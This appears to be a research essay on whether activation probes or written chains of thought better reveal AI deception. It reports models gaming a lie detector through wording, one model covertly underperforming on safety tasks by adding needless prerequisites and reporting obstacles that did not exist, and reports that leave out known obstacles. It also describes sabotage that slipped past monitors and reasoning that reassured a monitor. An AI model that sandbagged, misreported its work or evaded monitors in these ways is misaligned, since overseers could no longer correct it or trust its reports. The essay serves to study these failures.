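GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, which left the reward model few examples of successful lies to learn from. It also did so when training strongly penalized departures from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception down towards zero, while a weak one let about 90% of answers become undetected lies. At the weakest penalty, the answers all followed a strange template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

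The detector never read the trained model's activations during training, so this result does not prove that models learn to hide lies in their activations. It read only the original model's activations, and only to label the dataset. Since the original model was frozen, the detector's verdict depended only on the words of the answer, and the direct term was zero. The trained models had found wordings that the fixed detector failed to flag. The repeated template fits this explanation, and so does Cundy and Gleave's remark that adversarial wording can fool the detector.

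The study is therefore strong evidence that training shapes text to suit whatever grades it, including a grader that uses a probe. This is bad news for developers who hope a probe will make a labelling scheme hard to game. But the reported rates of deception and evasion don't show whether a probe on the trained models' own activations would have exposed the lies.

The evasion was also incomplete. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above honest ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the lies while raising more false alarms. Training rewarded the model based on the detector's labels, so scores further below the threshold earned no extra reward.

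### Probes that survived training

Other experiments have trained models on a probe's output without making the probe unreliable. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its false claims. The researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in such methods. Their probes rated each attempted correction using activations from a frozen copy of the model, and the rating served as a numerical reward in training.

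The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, using web search. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. The rest came from detecting doubtful claims as the model wrote and prompting it to revise them. After training, the reward probes could be used to select good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, though they say this might change with further optimisation.

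The direct term makes that outcome less surprising. With a frozen reader, changing a spare number in the trained model does not raise the reward, because that number is never passed to the reader. The model can earn a higher reward only by changing the text, either by writing something that misleads the reader, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, or by writing a better correction.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried to make a small model, Gemma-3-1B, reply less toxically to abusive comments. They compared using a frozen probe with training that differentiates through a probe. In one experiment, they used DPO and chose the preferred replies with either a probe on the starting model's activations or an ordinary text classifier. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe and to 11% with the classifier. New probes trained on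 the resulting models reached an AUROC of 0.926 after training with the probe, but only 0.770 after training with the classifier.

The method that used no activations did more damage to later probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This explanation is doubtful because both versions of DPO used only pairs of texts, with no information about why one was preferred. The difference might come from which pairs the two graders chose. It might also be noise, since Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe their results as noisy.

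Their other experiment differentiated through the probe. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the quantity that the optimiser tries to reduce:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × probe's estimated probability of toxicity

The trained model's replies were toxic 38% of the time without the penalty and 35% with it. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe when it was not used in training. Newly trained probes had an AUROC of 0.973 with the penalty and 0.958 without it. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the probe scores together without changing their order. If so, choosing a new threshold could restore much of the accuracy.

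This result is only weakly reassuring. A penalty that barely changed the behaviour may have put little pressure on the activations, and a reader can easily recognise toxicity in the text, so the experiment is weak evidence about hidden deception. More generally, fine-tuning can change a model's activations so that probes fail, as Kowalski and colleagues note, whether or not the model can control those activations while running.

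### Keeping the verdict out of training

Most defenders of activations can accept all of this. They propose keeping a probe's results out of training, so that training doesn't select activations for the results they produce. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gives a strict version of this rule, under which developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the technique they use to analyse that process. They need the technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on it would teach the model to defeat it. The rule covers chains of thought as well as activations.

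Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probes cost about $3,800 to run over 300 training steps, while having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same work would have cost about $344,000. A developer who uses probes only for monitoring gives up that saving and a way to reward qualities that are hard to judge from text.

Developers can still encourage honesty by how they reward text. In Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, let b be the reward for a bluff, r the reward for an honest answer with a valid list, and p the chance that the model's list is valid. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, so honesty should survive if pr is greater than b. If the model's lists are valid 77% of the time and each valid one earns 1, the reward for a bluff must be below 0.77. The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, finding bugs in programs, and school mathematics. No run that satisfied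 the rule at the start collapsed.

Some runs that started just short of the condition recovered, because a reward for valid lists also taught the model to produce more of them. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate, every run that started below the condition collapsed. Too large a reward for honest answers also did harm. With pr at three times b, two models meant to look for bugs ended up calling about half of correct programs buggy. The approach applies only where a program can check the honest answer, which rules out many of the questions people would most like to ask a model. But where it applies, it needs no probe, so the probe remains available as an independent check.

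A probe can become inaccurate even if its verdict is kept out of training. The ten bluffing models in the puzzle experiment show that ordinary training can move activations past an old threshold, so anyone using the probe has to test it again on the trained model, with new examples whose answers are known. Such examples are easy to generate for puzzles, but they may not exist for a capable model that may be lying about things its developers cannot check.

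The rule is also difficult to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is about chains of thought, but it warns that developers can accidentally put optimisation pressure on many properties of a model that they meant to hold out. The same could happen to probes, even without a mistake in the training code.

Suppose that 90% of a developer's training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. The developer never uses the probe in a reward, but discards every flagged model and starts again until one passes. Of every 1,000 runs, 90 would produce a deceptive model that passes and 99 an honest one that passes, so the model the developer keeps has about a 48% chance of being deceptive. The developer has used the probe's output to select the model, even though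 that output never entered a gradient. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitors that play no part in labelling. By the same reasoning, a developer would need at least one probe that plays no part in deciding which models to keep.

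## Written theories trained to be probable

Developers can protect a probe by keeping its outputs out of training. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to protect text in much the same way. He and his colleagues think that written explanations mislead people because of how developers train the models that write them. If that is right, developers can change the training and people can keep reading the explanations.

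In an April 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed with his interviewer that current language models probably represent the truth internally and then distort it in what they write. People who prefer activations to written explanations conclude from this that researchers should look inside the network, whereas Bengio concludes that developers should stop training models in ways that cause the distortion.

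Rewards from human raters are only one cause of persuasive habits in a model's writing. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, and that a model trained on their text learns those patterns along with the facts. A model can therefore pick up these habits by imitation before anyone scores its outputs. Changing the reward would not remove them, so Bengio's group wants to change the data as well.

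They would do this by attaching a source to almost every claim. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with a name and a date, and this new statement is true even though the original claim is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs enter the data as plain facts. When the system explains why someone wrote a claim, it also has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true rather than what a person would write about it. If flat-Earth text flooded the internet, the system should learn more about the people who write it but little about the Earth.

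### Weighing theories by length and fit

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model writes theories, which are sets of statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. A separate inference network answers questions by estimating the probability that a statement is true. The world model should sample each theory in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood:

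weight of a theory = 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose there are only two theories, A and B, which take 100 and 103 bits to write down. A's prior probability is then 2³, or 8, times B's. If the observed data are four times as probable under B as under A, A's posterior probability is still twice B's, and the world model should sample A two-thirds of the time.

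The inference network learns to approximate the weighted average of all the theories' predictions, partly from examples that the world model generates. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under theory A and a 40% chance under theory B, the network should output ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%. Someone who read only A, the leading theory, would think the risk was 1%.

A theory's weight depends on how short it is and how well it fits the data, not on whether anyone finds it convincing. Defenders of activations value them because they aren't shaped by what people find convincing, and Bengio's group wants written theories to share this property.

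### The price of a hidden agenda

A theory could explain the data well and also contain hidden instructions or goals. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the hidden content would make the theory longer and so lower its prior probability. Ten extra bits divide the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. They add that the inference network has limited computing power, so using any of it on a plan to take over would make the network's predictions worse somewhere else. They also say this threat needs more research.

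The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the agenda doesn't improve the theory's fit. The penalty for a theory's length applies once, while improvements in fit multiply with every observation. If ten extra bits made each of 100 independent observations 10% more probable, the likelihood would rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which outweighs the length penalty of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. There is no reason to expect most agendas to improve predictions, but an addition that explained some of the data could also carry a goal.

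The factor of 1,024 also applies to each agenda separately, and there may be many. If adding any of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings to an honest theory gave it an agenda, the agendas' combined weight would equal the honest theory's. If only one possible addition in a million produces a working agenda, their combined weight is about a millionth of the honest theory's, however long the additions are. So the argument depends on how rare agendas are among possible additions, which can't be determined by counting the bits in one agenda.

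The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, and the 2025 paper doesn't specify one. The words could also come to mean something other than what readers take them to mean. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he had arguments against such drift but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested comparing the system's use of words with that of a normal language model.

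*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published in July, extends the description-length argument to this problem. The same statement has to help explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions from many sources, so a secret second meaning would take extra bits to specify and would have to fit the data enough better to offset them. This is plausible for a meaning that differs from the ordinary one everywhere, but one that differs only in rare cases would fit the data almost as well, so the argument would depend mostly on how many bits it takes to specify the exceptions.

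For comparing text with activations, the prior's most important limit is that it penalizes only what a theory contains, so an agenda in the inference network's weights adds no bits to any theory. The network can also affect which theories rank highest. Calculating the likelihood exactly is usually impractical, so Bengio and colleagues expect that the network may have to estimate it. If it underestimated an honest theory's likelihood by a factor of 1,024 relative to a rival with ten extra bits, the error would cancel the rival's whole penalty. The point about limited computing power also applies to the inference network, but the paper gives no figure for how much an agenda would reduce the network's accuracy.

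### An untrusted generator and a neutral estimator

The March 2026 version by Fornasiere and colleagues relies less on the honesty of whatever writes the theories. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator judges how probable they are. The method can tolerate a generator that sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to results about mathematical proofs in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover.

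The estimator can do this because it assigns probabilities to statements, whereas an ordinary language model assigns them to words. "The bridge is safe" may be a very likely sentence in an engineer's report and still be false. The probability that a whole argument holds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps are true. Suppose the generator writes a persuasive three-step argument that a program is safe, and the estimator gives the steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. The whole argument then has a probability of about 9%, and a reader can see that the last step is the weak one. Bengio contrasts this with ordinary chains of thought, which don't have to break down into steps that anyone can check this way.

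To keep the estimator neutral, Fornasiere and colleagues require what they call consequence invariance. Training may reward the estimator for fitting a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after someone uses its estimates. Bengio and colleagues specify in the July paper that this also forbids choosing between saved versions of the network by how they perform after release. The rule therefore does more than keep a reader's verdict out of the gradient, since it would also forbid developers to keep discarding models until they find one that gives users the answers they like.

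The estimator still has to predict the effects of its own estimates, since an election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking how probable an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer, then repeating the question for other answers. They describe getting accurate replies to such hypothetical questions as an open problem.

Consequence invariance alone does not protect the estimator from the generator. If developers reward the generator for arguments that the estimator rates highly, the generator could learn which falsehoods the estimator overrates, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to write lies that a fixed detector missed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio warned that an AI agent trained separately from the guardrail that checks its actions could similarly find cases the guardrail gets wrong. He proposes training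 the two together, so that the agent isn't optimised in places where the guardrail is uncertain.

The generator also has to make its causal claims explicit. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make any goals harder to hide, even if the estimator ends up with unintended preferences, because predictions have to pass through a written causal model that people can inspect.

### Whether trust returns to the activations

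An obvious objection is that the estimator is itself an opaque neural network. Anyone can read the steps in the three-step argument, but the estimate of 0.1 that undermines it comes from the estimator's activations. The 2025 paper grants that the network's quick, intuitive answers "will generally remain uninterpretable". Bengio and colleagues compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but can't explain every snap judgement about where the water will go. They also use the example of Go, whose nine rules fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a large network. Someone who has read the rules still can't tell from them why the network chose a move.

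The July 2026 paper renames the generator the Explainer and the estimator the Predictor, and states more clearly that the Explainer is not an independent source of truth. The Explainer selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies all their probabilities, so a systematic error in the Predictor could corrupt both an answer and the explanation that appears to support it. The Predictor can also answer a question directly, without written statements, in which case the answer does not pass through a causal model that people can inspect.

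Trust in the written theory rests on the estimator's computation, but that doesn't mean anyone has to read the activations. The proposed answer is that good training and checks on the written statements can provide much of the assurance needed. Suppose the estimator gives statement A a probability of 0.9, and gives statement B a probability of 0.9 if A is true. B must then have a probability of at least 0.81. If the estimator gives B a probability of 0.1 when asked directly, anyone can see the contradiction, and the training objective penalises it. Burns and colleagues used a simpler consistency requirement when they searched activations for truth. Under either requirement, a set of false answers can still be consistent.

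Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network could hold beliefs that never surface as written statements. They argue that a hidden goal pursued by the network would still have to show up somewhere. Either it appears in the explanations, or the estimator has to keep making coordinated errors about safety, which training penalises and which few networks would make by chance. They express the second part as a bound:

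chance of a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, to use invented figures, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both R and C should be small but doesn't measure them.

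Even if the bound holds, it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It doesn't guarantee that the estimator's answer about any one program matches what the network represents internally. This reply is therefore more useful for addressing worries about long-running deception than for deciding whether to believe a single answer.

Bengio's 2025 talk comes closer to the second question. He argues that the system may withhold what it knows by answering "unknown", but that people can trust it when it is confident. The July paper makes this precise by comparing the estimator's answer with the ideal probability, which is what exact calculation from the same prior and data would give. One failure would be an estimate above 95% when the ideal probability is below 90%. The paper assumes that the estimator converges on the ideal probabilities, in which case such failures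 become vanishingly rare with enough training. After any finite amount of training, the estimator may still be overconfident on some questions, and the ideal probability can be wrong if the data are poor.

Activations therefore remain useful even if the training works as intended. A confident written answer would be good evidence, but "unknown" could mean either that the network has no relevant information or that it has some and hasn't put it into words. A probe might distinguish these cases. It would also have a fair chance of being reliable, since readers' verdicts would not have shaped the estimator's activations either. On this position, the training objective matters more than whether a person reads the text or the activations.

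The position gives no reason to trust what current models write, which developers trained on unlabelled human writing and then on people's approval. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his mathematical guarantees require training a network from scratch. He also hopes to fine-tune existing models with the new objective and show that they become more honest, but that would be an experimental finding without the guarantees.

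## How far written explanations are shaped for their readers

Bengio and the people who prefer activations both say that much of what is wrong with written explanations comes from their being selected to persuade readers. But an explanation can be wrong for reasons unrelated to its readers, so evidence that models explain themselves badly doesn't establish why.

Suppose a model picks option B in an exam because a note beside the question says that a professor favours B. The model may leave the note out of its explanation, and it may also invent a justification, such as a calculation that ends in B. In both cases the explanation doesn't match what decided the answer, even if nobody reads it. It misleads only when somebody believes it, for example an examiner who would otherwise have noticed the copying. The clearest sign that explanations are selected to persuade would be text that leaves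 a trusting reader worse informed than no text would.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can measure how often written explanations leave out a cause of the answer by supplying that cause themselves. In April 2025, a team at Anthropic gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, test questions with hints about how to answer them. When a hint changed a model's answer, the team could check whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine.

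In another experiment, the team rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints. The reward was for the choice of answer, and the models could get it without convincing anyone, so the false justifications don't show that training selected for persuasive explanations. The models may have picked up the habit of arguing for a conclusion from the human writing they learned to imitate, as Fornasiere and colleagues would expect.

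Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to how such studies count omissions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they argue that a hint can change the written steps even if the model never mentions it. In one of their examples, the model has to say whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. It first reasons that the coin would sink or be unable to move freely, and answers no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it reasons that the flowing mercury pulls the coin along, and answers yes.

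The second explanation would count as unfaithful under a test that checks only for a mention of the professor. Other tests check whether the model uses its own text. One test replaces the chain of thought with meaningless filler to see whether the answer changes. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

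The two kinds of test measure different things. The professor's hint changed the step about flowing mercury, and that step may well have led to the answer. A reader can find in the text which physical claim the answer rests on, but can't tell whether the model would have made that claim without the hint. The latter matters more for finding out what a model believes, because a model that argues for whatever a professor suggests has given little evidence that it believes any of it. So the hint study's percentages may understate how much of their reasoning the models wrote down, but they are a fair measure of how often the models disclosed the hint.

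Newer models also fail to disclose such influences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a set of health questions in which a controlled change to the prompt shifts Astra's answers, and the chain of thought then gives a reason that looks independent of the change. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Users read the final answers, so this is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that text becomes less candid the more it is written for readers.

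A written explanation can also leave out how a model is behaving over a whole task. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra coding tasks that differed only in whether they were described as safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

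Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model treats the tasks as "sketchy" but avoids refusing outright. If he is right, something in Astra's computation lowered the quality of its work, and Astra mostly didn't write it down. A probe might have detected it, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

OpenAI has also found omissions in the reports that models write about finished work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles. People read such reports and may well prefer ones that describe smooth progress, so selection for persuasive reports is a plausible cause, though OpenAI's finding doesn't establish it.

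### Deliberation after the answer is settled

A planted hint reveals one influence that the researchers chose in advance. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* instead compares a model's text with its activations while it works through a question. The study used multiple-choice questions and two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, along with smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. At points throughout each chain of thought, the researchers estimated the model's final answer by three methods:

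- A probe predicted the answer from the activations.
- A second language model guessed it from the text so far.
- In "forced answering", the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once.

On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final answer from the start, while the second model took longer. In one history question, the probe predicted an answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, but the model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went over each option several times. Goodfire calls this mismatch performative reasoning. On harder questions that required several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, which suggests the models were working out the answer as they wrote.

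For easy questions, the activations contained an answer that a reader of the text could not yet see. The comparison between GPT-4o and Apollo Research's deception probes did not show this kind of advantage. But forced answering, which doesn't use activations, also recovered the early answer, so a person could have learned it by asking. The models also stated their answers in the end. The study therefore doesn't test whether a probe can find a belief that a model would deny when questioned.

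The gap also does not show that the models were performing for an audience, despite the name, and Goodfire says it does not mean to ascribe deception to them. Goodfire attributes the gap to training, which rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the chain of thought only has to be useful to the model. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text made no difference to the answer, but it occasionally helped, so a reward based on accuracy would favour it unless training also penalised length.

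Some of the text that seemed performative was informative too. Responses in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many expressions such as "Wait" or "Aha" as those in which it was less confident. A reader could learn something about the model's uncertainty by counting these expressions, although individual ones did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

Reading the activations also required the right probe. Linear probes applied to one token at a time reached at most 31.85% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probes, which combined activations from many tokens, averaged 87.98% on the easier questions. With only the single-token probes, the researchers might have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the answer.

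### Chains of thought that reassure a monitor

The most direct evidence that a chain of thought can leave its reader worse informed comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In a simulated security test, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought.

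Exame, which took these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, notes that the card gives neither the number of records nor the reason the monitor got worse. If both conditions used the same records, the percentages could come from as few as 37 records, with 7 missed the first time and 19 the second. The magazine also gives no false-positive rate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the monitor flagged 10% of innocent records when it saw only actions, and 6% when it also saw the chain of thought. The likelihood ratio of a flag would be 81/10 in the first case and 49/6 in the second, or about 8 in both. The extra text would then have made the monitor flag fewer records without making its flags less reliable. If the false-positive rate stayed at 10%, the ratio would fall from 8.1 to 4.9, and the flags would be less reliable.

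Written explanations may be shaped to persuade their readers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes earlier tests by AISI in which the model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task. In the subset of runs most likely to produce this behaviour, the model considered the scope in its chain of thought every time, and often went ahead anyway. A monitor could mistake this reasoning for caution.

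AISI notes that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so their failures may be correlated. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full chains of thought, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. A monitor from another company might have missed fewer violations. Several pages of reasoning may also have distracted the monitor from a few suspicious actions.

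By contrast, in OpenAI's standard evaluations, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Chain-of-thought monitors are most useful when the actions are ambiguous, for instance when a model does badly on a test and may have done so on purpose. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

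OpenAI also ran a test in which it told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside a genuine coding task. Monitors that saw Astra's actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that saw only its chain of thought, and a specialised monitor that saw everything caught nearly all of it. In one of the exceptions, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored copy of a model, and the specialised monitor accepted its description of the change as a narrow, permitted test. Astra had been told to avoid detection, so the example shows that it can write misleading explanations when instructed to, but it is little evidence of what training has selected it to write otherwise.

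### Reshaping the reasoning on request

A model can adjust its explanations for particular readers while it is running only if it has some control over what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this control over the chain of thought. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword or using only lowercase letters. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models tested followed these instructions in only 0.1 to 15.4% of cases. Some models wrote that they must not use a word and then used it anyway.

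The same models could readily follow such instructions in their final answers. This is good evidence that they could not tailor their chains of thought to a monitor at will. It is weaker evidence about whether training selected for a persuasive style, because a model could have acquired such a style over millions of training examples and still be unable to change it when a user asks, much as a person may be unable to drop an accent.

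A later study suggests that the low scores partly reflect how models habitually begin their reasoning. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, almost always start with "Okay". In both models, the word had a probability above 99% without special instructions and above 98% when an instruction called for a different opening or style. A model told to write entirely in capitals therefore breaks the rule with its first word. On the four tasks where the researchers could check compliance token by token, about 98 to 99% of failed responses broke the rule at the first token.

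The researchers then prevented the models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright". Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.078 to 0.254 for Qwen and from 0.029 to 0.225 for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised the averages further, to 0.490 and 0.374. So the models had more control than they showed in the original test, and fairly simple interventions could bring it out.

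However, to hide something, a model has to leave information out, and writing in capitals doesn't help with that. Van Deventer and colleagues found that omission behaves like a separate ability. When they supplied the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, the model became much better at many tasks that involved adding or restyling text, but only slightly better at omitting a given word. Across twelve models, those that did well at adding and restyling text tended to do slightly worse at omission, with an average correlation of −0.29.

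Models that were better at adding and restyling text generally had chains of thought that were more informative to a monitor, while models that were better at omission often had less informative ones. An average over all the tasks, like the 0.1 to 15.4% range, therefore mixes an ability that may threaten monitoring with others that don't seem to.

The range is also out of date. OpenAI reports newer scores on the question-answering part of CoT-Control, and compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the shares that followed the instruction were:

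| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase from Sol to Astra held for all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models had to name the official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and were instructed to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 discussed whether it had to obey and then named William Clark in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly, so a reader could not tell from its chain of thought how it arrived at the answer.

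Astra sometimes adjusts its text without being instructed to. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling it that a monitor would read its chain of thought led it to write disproportionately little, which is a response to its reader, whatever produced the tendency. It also occasionally evaded monitors that saw only its chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no chain of thought, only calls to software tools.

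This control has a limit. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. The question about the masked official needed only recall, so the model could write about a desk and a mug in its chain of thought. If a problem is hard enough that the model has to write down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in some readable form. This fits what Goodfire found on harder questions, where the text kept pace with the activations.

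### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Developers can avoid training the chain of thought to persuade by scoring only final answers, as OpenAI recommends. The company says it is "fairly confident", though not certain, that no significant direct grading pressure acted on Astra's chain of thought. Redwood Research's account of Anthropic's repeated accidents shows how easily a developer can grade the chain of thought by mistake.

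Shielding doesn't stop training from changing the chain of thought. Let c be the chain of thought, a the final answer, and R(a) a reward that depends only on the answer. The probability of the whole text is p(c) times p(a|c), the probability of the answer given the chain of thought. The selection term in the gradient then splits into two averages:

E[R(a) ∇log p(c)] + E[R(a) ∇log p(a|c)]

Because of the left-hand average, training still makes a chain of thought more likely if it tends to lead to highly rewarded answers, even though the grader never sees the chain of thought.

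Training on reward can produce false justifications even when it doesn't select for persuading anyone else. Suppose a model earns 1 for choosing option B and 0 otherwise, as in the experiment that rewarded wrong answers. To use invented figures, it might choose B 90% of the time after writing "the hint says B", and 99% of the time after making up an argument for B, because the argument leaves less room for doubt. Its average reward would be 0.90 with the admission and 0.99 with the made-up argument, so training would favour the argument. The only reader that affects the reward is the model itself, as it computes its answer. The hint study didn't test this explanation.

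A shielded chain of thought therefore differs little from an activation in how far training selects it to persuade. Training keeps it because later computation uses it, and no outside reader's judgment of it changes the weights. Final answers and reports still differ from activations in this respect, because developers can hardly avoid grading the text that people use.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not fully shield it from their preferences. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer, so if graders reward confident, reassuring answers, the reasoning can take on that tone too. Activations also depend on these weights, but a shift in them misleads only someone whose probe is sensitive to it, while a change of tone in the reasoning misleads a human reader directly.

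Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, even though graders apparently didn't score the reasoning directly. OpenAI doesn't know why, but found that the increase accompanied a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Leaving the text ungraded removes one reason for a model to write what readers want, but the model can still become able to do so when an instruction or goal calls for it. Researchers need separate experiments to measure whether models have similar control over their activations.

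Models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning, which gives activations an advantage that has little to do with persuasion. A model can answer without writing a chain of thought, but not without computing activations. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold with Astra. For those tasks, even an honest text may contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI now lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

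## Whether a model can control its own activations

Training changes a model's activations by changing its weights, but a running model might also change its own activations in response to an instruction or a reason to hide something. Keeping a probe's results out of training would not prevent this, because it could happen even if no reward had ever depended on an activation.

When training moved the bluffing models' activations past a probe's threshold, anyone could have noticed by running the usual check, which is to test the probe on freshly labelled puzzles. A model that could set its own activations might also evade that check by leaving them alone during the test and changing them only when it had something to hide. The catch rate measured in the test would then be far higher than the real one.

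Lindsey (2026) remarks in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that every model controls its activations in a trivial sense, because its weights determine them. He was looking for something closer to the deliberate control people have over some of their thoughts, so he tested whether a model changes its activations when instructed to or offered a reward.

### Thinking about aquariums

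Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude models to copy a sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while they wrote. In a second version, he told them not to think about the word. Both times he told them to write only the sentence, so their output should look the same either way.

He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence lined up with the word's direction. To find such a direction, researchers typically record the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about aquariums" and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey compared each activation h with the direction c by their cosine similarity:

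cos(h, c) = h·c / (|h| |c|)

Here |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if h and c point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), h·c is 3 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the similarity is 0.6.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above baseline when told not to. People have the same trouble when told not to think about a white bear.

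The promise "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" had about the same effect as the direct instruction. Positive wording alone did not have this effect, since the gap between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" was much smaller or absent.

Lindsey suspects that a model uses much the same mechanisms to think about a word as to write about it. In the older Claude 3 models, the word was still represented at the last layer, as if the model were about to write it. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation had faded to baseline by that layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output and someone reading the text couldn't notice it.

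### Six measures of control

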